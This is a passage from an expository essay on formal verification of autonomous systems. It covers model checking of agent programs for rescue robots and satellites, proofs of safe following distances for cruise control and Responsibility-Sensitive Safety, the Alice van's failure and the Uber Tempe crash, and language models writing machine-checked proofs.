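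The second robot, which lifts the rubble, receives messages from the searcher. Dennis and colleagues checked the two robots' programs separately. They proved that if the searcher believes it has found someone, it eventually sends a message, and that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, these results together imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter will eventually believe the person is free.

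A more realistic version of the lifter keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. Nobody can prove that this lifter will ever believe the person is free, because the rubble might never clear. The proof shows instead that the lifter will eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them. This may be the most anyone can ask of a rescue robot's program alone.

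### Satellites with failing thrusters

The rescue program was a teaching example, but the satellite program came from a separate engineering project, and its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is within view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so the satellite must handle many faults alone. The module had to move a satellite into its place in a formation. The satellite had thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines, and the module had to switch lines if a drop in pressure showed that one had ruptured.

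The engineers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke pieces of hardware at chosen moments, and in a test facility, where people pushed model satellites off course. The model checker then found situations for which the program had no proper plan. In one, the module had already abandoned its manoeuvre when it received a report that a thruster had just broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the same thruster was broken again. Such cases arise only when information changes quickly and in an awkward order, which a tester might not think to try. The engineers added plans to cover them. This is the study's most persuasive result, because testing and model checking examined the same program and only model checking found these faults.

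The searches ran on a laptop with a dual-core processor.

| What the checker proved, given stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures: it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail: it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, three thrusters may fail: it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
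| One satellite in a group: it eventually believes it has reported its position to the leader | 472 | 3 min 34 s |
| Leader of four satellites: it eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites: after a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The requirement proved for three thrusters is weaker than the one proved for a single thruster. A satellite would satisfy the three-thruster requirement just by believing that a thruster was broken, even if it then did nothing. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite recovers, assuming that changing a fuel line always works, but they managed this only for a single thruster. AJPF searches the program together with an automaton, built from the requirement, that tracks the conditions still to be met. With the repair conditions for two more thrusters,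 the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

The searches were exhaustive only within certain limits. To keep them manageable, the researchers treated reasoning as instantaneous, so facts could change only when the module took an action. In the single-satellite searches, the satellite always headed for the middle of a line, although the program allowed for seven named positions. The proofs for the group left out thruster failures, corrupted messages and messages from unknown senders. The paper lists the inputs for each search, so readers can see what each result covers.

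### Why the search grows

A module that receives n yes-or-no facts can receive 2ⁿ combinations of them. The satellite without failures received two facts, giving four combinations. With three unreliable thrusters, it received eight facts, giving 256. The number of states grew even faster, from 33 to 16,609. A state includes what the program has already recorded and started to do, as well as the latest inputs.

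This growth is usually called state explosion, and faster computers only partly offset it. If search time doubles with each new fact, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts in the same time.

The time per state is a separate and easier problem. The satellite searches in the table's first and third rows took roughly 0.3 seconds per state, which is very slow for a computer. AJPF executes the real program to generate each state, and it slows down further where the program does a lot of logical inference. That is why one search of the leader's program took 18 minutes to cover 1,381 states, while another covered 1,563 in 11 minutes. Better software could greatly reduce these times, but the number of states would still grow at the same rate.

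Dividing the system does more to slow the growth. If the leader's 1,381 states could occur in every combination with the 472 states of each of four followers, a joint search would face about 70 trillion states and, at 0.3 seconds per state, take more than 600,000 years. The true figure would be smaller because many of those combinations could never occur. Checking the leader and one follower separately took less than half an hour. The division works because satellites affect one another's decisions through a few kinds of message. Cars on a motorway also interact through their movements, so it is harder to list briefly what one car's module needs to assume about the others.

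### Keeping the module small

A module for city driving would need far more facts and plans than one for a satellite that moves to the middle of a line. In the 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher, one of the method's developers, how transparent such systems would remain as they grew, and suggested comparing 100,000 logical rules with a probabilistic network of 100,000 nodes. Fisher answered that rules stay fairly readable as their number increases, but that the methods for proving things about them "do not scale so well". He said that verifying a very large agent was likely to be infeasible, so the intention was to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped that a good logical language could replace 100,000 nodes with 1,000 rules, or even 100.

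Keeping the checked module small is a sensible engineering policy, but it complicates the larger argument because other components must do the work moved out of the module. In Fisher's designs, planning components sit in the lower layers, and the agent calls them and picks among the options they produce. If a planner offers only three routes and all of them are dangerous, the car will do something dangerous even if the agent chooses impeccably. A smaller module makes the second premise easier to satisfy and the first one harder, because engineers have checked fewer of the safety-critical choices. The module also depends on coarser facts, each of which has to summarise more of the road.

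The policy is to resist making the agent more complex, although Fisher himself thought this would probably happen as applications became more sophisticated.

The nuclear inspection robot takes the policy close to its limit, because its agent has a single plan and ordinary, unverified navigation software chooses the route. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their design for bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards, where engineers can state the safety rules explicitly, a description that fits a nuclear store better than a city street.

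Requirements that combine probability, time, belief and intention are also difficult to verify. In the same interview, Fisher gave an example he would like to verify: when somebody asks a robot a question, there is at least an 80 per cent probability that it believes the request has been made and intends to reply within 30 seconds. In 2014 his group could verify either agents or probabilities but was still developing ways to do both at once. Eleven years later, Benjumea and colleagues reported that AJPF still supported neither probabilities nor explicit timing.

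### What cheaper proofs change

Fisher gave this answer when formal verification required years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Proofs also tend to be much longer than the programs they verify. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

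AI has since made proofs far easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on unusual inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 starting points for such tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), or about 750,000 lines for each. No team of people would write that much by hand. No one has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

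Language models that write proofs answer the objection of scale only where writing the proof is the obstacle. In model checking, people write the program, the requirement and the stand-in for the outside world, and the computer then searches the possible states for a violation, so nobody has to write a proof. The satellite search took more than an hour because there were 16,609 states to visit, and a language model that writes proofs would not reduce that number.

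Theorem proving avoids the search. AJPF establishes that the rescue robot visits every square of a nine-square grid if it never sees anybody, but a sixteen-square grid needs a new and longer search. A single mathematical proof can cover grids of every finite size, and it doesn't get longer as the grid grows. Each time the robot leaves a square, it records that square as empty, so the number of squares left to check falls by one. That number is finite and cannot fall below zero, so the robot must eventually run out of squares to check.

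Claude's OSS-Fuzz proofs show the same advantage at full size. They use general reasoning to cover every input below 64 megabytes. Such an input can contain up to half a billion bits, so there are around 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, too many for any computer to try one by one.

Finding the general argument, however, used to take the most work. For the satellite, the argument might consist of a proof that recovery works for any one thruster and a proof that repairs to different thrusters never interfere. The second proof could be difficult, and it might fail because the program contains a real fault. If AI can find such arguments with little effort, engineers can use them where a search would take too long. They could also combine the two methods by proving that a small model faithfully represents a large program and then searching the small model.

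Fisher's expectation that very large agents would be infeasible to verify is therefore probably too pessimistic by now. This inference needs some caution because it comes from work on a different kind of software. The OSS-Fuzz proofs all show much the same thing, that a program finishes without crashing or misusing memory, within a model of one type of processor and operating system. That requirement can be written without knowing what a library is for, whereas the requirements for a decision-making module depend on its job, and a person has to decide what they are. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the rescue robot supports their claim, since its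 proof took only a small search and a few lines of logic, and the difficult part was noticing that the person might crawl.

### Checking what a language model has written

AI can also write the module itself or its formal model. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), for example, a language model writes a description of a system in Event-B, a formal language in which each possible event has a guard and an effect, much like a plan in Gwendolen. A model checker and a theorem prover check the description, and the language model uses their feedback to repair it. Among other things, the model checker looks for deadlocks, states in which no event can occur. The satellite program had a related fault when events arrived for which it lacked a proper plan.

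Checking an Event-B description does not check the program that runs on the vehicle, because someone still has to turn the description into code. AJPF avoids that step by running the code itself, whether a person or a language model wrote the plans. A module written by a language model therefore need not be any harder to verify than one written by hand, provided that it is a fixed program with a manageable number of states. This method does not carry over to a language model that chooses each action directly, because there are no written plans for the checker to run through. *Lean4Agent* (2026) addresses a case between these two by representing the plans of language-model agents as linked steps in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that software can examine the plans formally.

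If the language model writes new plans while the vehicle is operating, the time a check takes matters. The satellite search with one unreliable thruster took about seven minutes, which would fit easily within a 90-minute orbit. A satellite could hold its position, check a proposed plan and adopt it only if it passed. A car closing on a slower one has a few seconds, so unless its checks are far faster, it can use only plans its developers have already checked.

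## From a correct choice to safe motion

The model checker established that the motorway car's module commands acceleration only while it has the belief "safe". Within the program, "safe" is only a label, and renaming it would not change the states the search visits or the result. A second proof, about how cars move, connects the label to physical distances and times. The fifth premise depends on this second proof, because a correct choice keeps people safe only if the car then moves as the engineers assumed.

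### Program steps and equations of motion in one model

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, while the car's position and speed change continuously. A hybrid program describes both by combining ordinary program steps with differential equations. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) models two cars in a straight lane, a leader and a follower, with a hybrid program that repeats a cycle any number of times.

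At the start of each cycle, both cars choose an acceleration. The leader can choose anything from −B to A, where B is the hardest braking and A the strongest acceleration that any car can manage. The follower has three options:

- It can always brake, at any rate from b to B. Here b is the weakest emergency braking of any car on the road.
- If the gap passes a test, which Loos and colleagues call Safe, it can choose anything from −B to A.
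- If it has stopped, it can stay where it is.

Each car's position x then changes at the rate of its speed (x′ = v), and its speed changes at the chosen acceleration (v′ = a). This phase lasts at most ε seconds, the longest any car takes to get new readings and react to them. Then the cycle starts again.

The model deliberately leaves open what the leader does and which permitted acceleration the follower chooses. A theorem about the model therefore covers every cruise control that keeps to the three options. This is also why engineers can apply the same test during operation to a controller they haven't verified.

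### Deriving the safe gap

Let x_f and v_f be the follower's position and speed, and x_l and v_l the leader's. In the worst case, the leader starts braking at B just after the follower has taken a reading, and brakes until it stops. The follower has not yet detected this, so it accelerates at A for the full ε seconds and then brakes at only b.

With a stopping distance of v_l²/(2B), the leader comes to rest at

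x_l + v_l²/(2B)

During the delay the follower covers εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further

(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

Adding the two distances to x_f gives the follower's stopping point. It has to lie behind the leader's:

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The factor A/b + 1 appears in this test because each metre the follower travels while accelerating adds more than a metre to the distance it needs to stop. The follower must also brake to lose the speed it gained.

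Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 5, B = 8 and A = 2 m/s², and ε = 0.5 s. The follower needs 90 m to brake to a stop, and the delay adds 1.4 × 15.25 = 21.35 m. The leader needs 56.25 m to stop. The required gap is therefore 90 + 21.35 − 56.25, or about 55 m, which the follower covers in 1.8 seconds at its initial speed. The difference between the two cars' braking rates accounts for nearly 34 m of the gap, and the delay accounts for the rest.

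### Why the cars never touch

This calculation deals with one emergency, but a car makes thousands of decisions on a drive, and no sequence of them may end in a crash. Loos and colleagues therefore looked for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the program can make false. Theirs requires the follower to be behind the leader and to have a stopping point behind the leader's if both braked at once:

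x_f < x_l and x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Unlike the invariant, the test includes a reaction time, because it must guarantee that the invariant will still be true up to ε seconds later.

The motion of the two cars' stopping points shows why the invariant continues to hold. The leader's stopping point moves at a rate of v_l(1 + a_l/B), where a_l is the leader's acceleration. The leader can't brake harder than B, so this rate is never negative and the stopping point never moves back towards the follower.

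The follower's stopping point moves at a rate of v_f(1 + a_f/b). If the follower brakes at b or harder, its stopping point stays put or moves backward. If the follower is standing still, its stopping point doesn't move. If it passed the test and chose to accelerate, its stopping point advances by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) before the next decision, which is the margin the test required. In every case, the follower's stopping point is still behind the leader's when the next cycle begins.

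The invariant also rules out contact before the cars reach their stopping points. If the cars touched, their positions would be equal, and the invariant would give v_f²/b < v_l²/B. Since B is at least as large as b, the follower would have to be slower than the leader, but a slower car can't catch up with a faster one ahead of it.

Loos and colleagues checked their proof with KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X. Their model simplifies driving by assuming that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly, that readings are exact and arrive within ε seconds, and that the lane is straight. The cars have no length, though one can account for length by adding it to the follower's position. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors, curved lanes and clock synchronisation to future work.

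### Joining the two proofs

Dennis and colleagues took "safe" in their cruise-control program to mean that the gap passes this test. The two results then fit together in three steps:

1. Whenever the module orders acceleration, it believes "safe".
2. Whenever it believes "safe", the actual gap passes the test.
3. Whenever the gap passes the test, the follower can accelerate for up to ε seconds without breaking the invariant.

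The model checker proved step 1 by visiting 7,127 states in just under seven minutes. KeYmaera proved step 3 by algebra over the real numbers, since a search through infinitely many values would never finish. Step 2 remains an unproved assumption. Dennis and colleagues aimed to show that extra behaviour, such as trying to reach the speed limit and obeying the driver's pedals, doesn't lead the module to break the physical constraints.

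The chain is sound for acceleration, but the physics proof also depends on the car braking. In the model, a moving follower whose gap fails the test must brake at b or harder. A module that kept the car at 30 m/s and never braked would always satisfy "accelerate only if safe", but the car would still hit a leader that stopped.

The real program contains a plan that orders braking when "safe" disappears, so this gap is probably harmless here. But the theorem Dennis and colleagues report for the single lane covers only acceleration. The full guarantee would require proof that the module orders braking whenever it lacks "safe", and that the brakes take effect within the ε seconds the test allows for. The second requirement is a deadline, which AJPF can't express, so another tool or a measurement would have to show that it is met.

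A formula can also change between one proof and the next. Dennis and colleagues print a version of the test without the term εv_f, which is the distance the follower covers at its original speed during the delay. That distance is 15 m in the example, and omitting the term cuts the required gap from 55 m to 34 m. If a car used the shorter gap, in the worst case the leader would stop after 3.75 seconds and the follower would hit it almost immediately afterwards, at about 14.5 m/s (52 km/h).

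Neither proof would reveal the mistake. AJPF never calculates a gap, so the program would still pass. KeYmaera's theorem would still be true, but about a formula the car wasn't using. The mistake may be only in the printed paper, and the software that Dennis and colleagues tested may have used the right formula. Still, a proof covers only the formula that was proved, which is a good reason to generate code from the proved model, as *Slow Down, Move Over* does, rather than copy the formula by hand.

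Engineers can also use a proof about motion to find faults in an existing system. Jeannin and colleagues studied ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation system for preventing aircraft collisions, which gives pilots advisories such as "climb" or "descend". Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, credits formal methods with both proving safety and finding bugs in ACAS X. Both are possible because a theorem that states when an advisory is safe gives engineers a standard for checking the advisories the system issues, and any that fall outside it need explaining.

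### From two cars to a whole motorway

A rule that works for two or three cars can fail when the road fills up. Loos and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes by signalling the car ahead of its chosen space to speed up and the car behind to slow down. If two cars do this at once, one moving in ahead of a third car and the other behind it, the third car receives requests to slow down and to speed up, and can't comply with both.

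Their own model avoids such conflicts because each car has to respond only to the car directly ahead. The two-car proof lets the leader choose any acceleration between −B and A, and the follower stays within the same limits. The follower can therefore lead a third car without any new assumption, and the proof extends to any number of cars in the lane. The model also deals with a known danger in closely spaced convoys, where each driver's delay in reacting to the car in front adds to the last until somebody crashes, because every car keeps enough distance to stop in time whatever the cars ahead do.

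Loos and colleagues represent lane changes by letting cars appear in a lane and disappear from it. A car can leave a lane at any time, but it can enter one only if it would be safely behind the car ahead and the car behind would be safely behind it. A car that straddles a lane marking counts as being in both lanes. The final theorem covers any number of cars on a straight motorway with any number of lanes. If engineers change the cruise control, they have to repeat only the two-car part of the proof.

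The lane-changing program of Dennis and colleagues connects to this result the same way the single-lane program does. The model checker took 23 minutes to show that the module orders a move to either side only when it believes that side is safe.

The theorem is general, but it applies only where every car obeys the rules. That requires a fully automated motorway, and none exists yet. If a human driver swerves into a space 20 m ahead of the follower, the invariant can immediately become false, and the theorem then no longer applies.

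### Proving that the car is not to blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye wanted to prove a safety guarantee for driverless cars on roads shared with people. They began with the example of a car in the middle of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles. If the others close in, the middle car cannot prevent a collision, and it can avoid all such situations only by staying off the road. They concluded that it is impossible to guarantee no accidents, so they set out to guarantee that the car never causes one.

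The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model expresses mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules. A driver shouldn't hit the car in front, shouldn't cut in recklessly, shouldn't insist on right of way when others fail to give it, and should take care where visibility is poor. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so.

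*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes how to turn each rule into a statement that can be proved. For a given kind of situation, engineers write a condition that the car can check from present positions and speeds, and a "proper response", a way of driving. They then prove that the response avoids a collision whenever it starts while the condition holds. The car can therefore check the condition instead of predicting whether the response will avoid a collision.

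For two cars in one lane, the gap must exceed a minimum distance. The RSS formula for this distance uses different symbols but expands to the same expression as the test of Loos and colleagues, except that RSS replaces negative results with zero. The cars at 30 m/s again need 55 m. With another set of values that Hasuo quotes, a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s², they would need 70 m, because the gentler braking adds more distance than the quicker reaction saves.

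The situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum. During the response time, the rear car can do anything up to its maximum acceleration. It must then brake at at least the assumed minimum rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows this response never hits the car in front. They divide the drive into stretches, each of which starts at a moment that isn't dangerous:

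- If no danger arises during the stretch, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become dangerous before it could close.
- If danger does arise, the gap at that moment has only just reached the minimum distance. By the definition of that distance, the proper response prevents a collision.
- The stretch ends when the gap is safe again, or when the stopped car is allowed to set off. In both cases the next stretch starts under the same condition as the last one.

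The first stretch begins safely because the car is at rest, and each later stretch begins safely if the one before it did, so the argument applies to a drive of any length.

The rules also combine well. The car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately, and each response sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration. Obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change would spoil this. If a car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, much like the third car in the lane-change example.

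Hasuo compares RSS to a contract. Each car's proof assumes that the other cars behave responsibly, so each car must behave responsibly too. If everyone kept the contract, there would be no collisions, but Hasuo thinks it unrealistic to expect this of human drivers. When someone breaks the contract and a crash follows, the rules still help to identify who was responsible, which matters to manufacturers facing uncertain liability.

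That makes RSS a weaker guarantee than its mathematics may suggest, because a passenger wants to avoid injury, whoever is to blame. Hasuo fully proves that the rear car avoids the car in front, but argues only informally that the rear car's response respects the five principles, because nobody has defined them precisely. Still, it is hard to avoid weakening the promise from "no accidents" to "no accidents of its own making", since a proof about one car's software cannot guarantee how other drivers behave.

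### The numbers behind the theorem

Even when neighbouring cars behave well, the RSS proof holds only if the assumed braking limits are right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the inductive proof fails and there might be an accident. The rear car cannot detect what brakes the front car has. In the example at 30 m/s, small changes to the assumed values change the gap substantially.

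| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 55 m |
| The leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 66 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to react instead of 0.5 | 77 m |
| The follower's brakes achieve only 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 79 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 111 m |

In the last row, the most cautious case, the follower treats every car ahead as if it were already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. This is a fair way to settle what drivers may expect of one another, but it doesn't change how well tyres grip the road.

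*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these limits as part of a joint project to test and improve RSS from outside. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity, but owners can fit better brakes and stickier tyres. The car's own braking is uncertain too. Brakes weaken when they overheat, wear or get wet. Gravity works against them on a descent, and in a bend the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping.

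Conditions can also change halfway through a stop. Suppose a follower keeps the correct distance for a dry road, the leader brakes hard, and the follower then reaches a patch of ice. The cars may collide even though both have obeyed the rules up to that point. Always leaving enough distance for ice would prevent this, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that left such gaps on dry, level roads.

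They also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two vehicles come to rest, which is enough only if the one behind doesn't have the better brakes. Suppose a lorry can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the car behind it always brakes at 8 m/s² or more. Both are travelling at 30 m/s, with the same half-second delay and acceleration as before. The car's stopping distance is so much shorter than the lorry's that the formula allows a gap of zero. But during the delay, and for a moment afterwards, the car is moving faster than the lorry, so it needs a gap of almost 2 m to avoid touching it.

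Koopman and colleagues add a term for the closest approach during braking. The original proof was correct because it assumed that the rear car's minimum braking was weaker than the front car's maximum, a condition Hasuo calls crucial. Using the formula with values that violate this condition is dangerous, and an engineer might do so to shorten the gap behind a heavy vehicle. Loos and colleagues avoid this problem by applying one pair of limits to every car, with B at least as large as b.

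Koopman and colleagues would divide changing conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and, where possible, its own proof. A dry level road might be one set and a wet descent another. The proof for each set would remain exact, and the uncertainty would lie in whether the car has correctly identified the set it is in. They prefer this to putting probability distributions into the distance formula, because that could lose much of the benefit of a proof. The separation is sensible because engineers can support the identification with a statistical guarantee and the driving with a theorem. But it doesn't remove the hardest case, in which the car enters a new set of conditions while already braking.

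### When every part works and the vehicle does not

Alice was a Ford van that a team led by Caltech converted for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It had ten cameras, eight laser scanners and 48 separate programs. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, recount how it failed. Three parts of the control system were involved, each with a reasonable job:

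- The path planner produced a path for the van to follow and replaced it when circumstances changed.
- An obstacle-avoidance component slowed the van quickly if it came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the planned path.
- The interface to the hardware limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, to protect the steering system.

In its third task, Alice had to turn left sharply while merging into traffic. The planner produced a tight path, but the van was moving slowly, and a limit on steering at low speed kept it from turning fast enough. It strayed from the path, and the obstacle-avoidance component braked, which kept the steering limit in force. The planner then produced a new path with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated. Alice stuttered in the middle of a busy intersection and nearly collided, and the organisers disqualified it.

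None of the three components had broken down. The team had tested each one separately, against assumptions about the others that Mitra and colleagues describe as reasonable-sounding but informal. More than 300 miles of autonomous driving and extensive simulation had not revealed the problem, because it occurred only when a sharp turn, a low speed and a deviation large enough to trigger the brakes coincided. The team had not proved anything about the components, so the case is not evidence against proofs, although separate proofs based on the same informal assumptions could also have missed the fault.

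As a remedy, Mitra and colleagues recommend writing down everything a component's surroundings might do, including the other components, and analysing the component against all of it. Their examples of formal requirements show how this would have helped. One requires the vehicle to reach its next waypoint within a certain time, provided there are no incessant brake requests. An engineer who has to write down that condition will ask what prevents such requests, and nothing in Alice prevented them.

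In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues (2009) analysed Alice's controller in this way after the contest. They modelled the van's position, heading and speed with differential equations, and let new paths and brake requests arrive at any time between the controller's regular updates. Like Loos and colleagues, they looked for an invariant, in this case a region, surrounding the path, that the van never leaves. This doesn't require solving the equations of motion, only checking that the motion doesn't lead outwards at any point on the region's boundary and that the van can't get out between updates.

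The proof bounds how far the van strays from its path, but it holds only for paths with certain geometric properties, which the analysis also identified. Alice's planner had not been required to produce paths with those properties. The team had tested whether it could find a way through the intersection, but it also needed to find a path that the controller could follow at the van's speed.

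## When the system's beliefs about the world are false

The safety argument for the motorway car still assumes, without proof, that the gap is long enough whenever the module believes "safe". Cameras, laser scanners and usually a trained network produce that belief, and any of them can be wrong. The rescue robot's engineers assumed its sensors were correct, but a car maker has to find out how often its sensors are wrong and by how much.

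### Which errors the proofs can absorb

The theorem about the module holds even when the incoming facts are false, but false facts undermine the conclusion about the physical gap. How badly they do so depends on the kind of error.

| Error | Example on the motorway | What can absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The sensors fail to pick out the car ahead | A longer assumed reaction time, if the miss is brief |
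| Wrong class | A motorcycle gets the label "car" | A rule that treats all objects alike |
| Wrong position or speed | The gap is 50 m and the estimate is 55 m | An added margin, if the error has a known limit |
| Late report | News of the leader's braking arrives after 0.4 seconds | The reaction time already in the distance formula |
| Situation outside the vocabulary | Cones close the lane, and the module has no fact for cones | Nothing in the module |

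In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 77 m instead of 55 m to avoid a collision if the leader vanishes from its sensors for half a second. Allowing for a position error of up to 5 m adds 5 m to the gap. Errors in speed have a disproportionate effect because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. If the leader is travelling at 29 m/s rather than 30 m/s, its stopping distance is 3.7 m shorter than the formula assumes.

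Every such margin requires a limit on the error, and neither proof establishes one. A missing word in the system's vocabulary is a worse problem because no margin can compensate for it. Leahy and colleagues write that it is unclear how to verify that a system's own abstraction matches its surroundings.

### How often "safe" is false

Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, and at each one there is a one-in-100,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report "safe":

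10 × 3,600 × 1/100,000 = 0.36 false reports per hour

That is one every 2 hours and 47 minutes on average, whatever anyone has proved about the module.

Most of these false reports would do no harm. A false "safe" means that the follower could hit the leader if the leader braked as hard as possible, which rarely happens. The next report also arrives a tenth of a second later, and in that time a car accelerating at 2 m/s² gains only 0.2 m/s. Even so, Mobileye's target of one fatal accident in a billion hours would be met only if no more than one false report in 360 million led to a death.

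The average is correct even if the errors depend on one another, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose low sun blinds the camera for five seconds at a time, producing 50 false reports in a row. The average is still 0.36 false reports an hour, but they now come in one episode every 139 hours on average. In each episode the car could accelerate for the full five seconds, gain 10 m/s and travel 25 m further than if it had held its speed. An engineer who assumed independent errors would calculate the chance of 50 in a row as one in 10²⁵⁰ and ignore it.

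Runs like this are likely because perception errors depend on what the vehicle is doing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of camera images that blur at high speed and laser beams that reflect badly at certain angles. A car in such a state will usually still be in it a tenth of a second later.

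False alarms matter too, because a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is unpleasant to ride in and may get hit from behind. Developers therefore have a reason to delay the car's response to a warning, as Uber's did in the system that was driving in Tempe.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor safety procedures, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state oversight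 as contributing factors.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The system recorded no sensor fault, but it kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
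| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The perception system never labelled the woman a "pedestrian", and hand-written rules for predicting movement made that error dangerous. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, which together would have shown her crossing the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. If the system had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path correctly from her measured speed.

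The decision logic had separate faults. The system defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for a full second in case the alarm was false, without alerting the employee. After that second, it still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Its rules did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

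A rough calculation shows that the car could easily have avoided the crash without the faults in its labels and prediction rules, and that its emergency rules then kept it from making the crash less severe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and could have stopped with steady braking of 2.7 m/s², well within ordinary driving. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 m away. If it had started to brake at once, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph because braking force would have built up so slowly. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Only full braking with no delay, which no real brakes achieve, could have stopped the car in that distance.

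After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake immediately. It then ran a later version of the software on the recorded sensor data. That version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself. Because the new version also contained other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of any one repair.

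Formal verification would have helped with only part of this. A model checker could easily have found the one-second delay, which violates the requirement that the car brake whenever it believes a collision is imminent. But Uber's engineers had added the delay on purpose, so the check would have exposed a choice that they then had to defend. Model checking would not have found the wrong labels. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the decision logic did not believe that anything fully blocked the car's path, and a module proven correct would have kept driving on the same information. Road testing had not led to a fix either, although the NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and that their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

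### Stating how much error a controller can take

Nobody can prove that a network reads every image correctly, because nobody can define mathematically which images show, say, a car half a metre left of the lane's centre. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead worked out how wrong the network's estimate can be before the controller acts on it unsafely.

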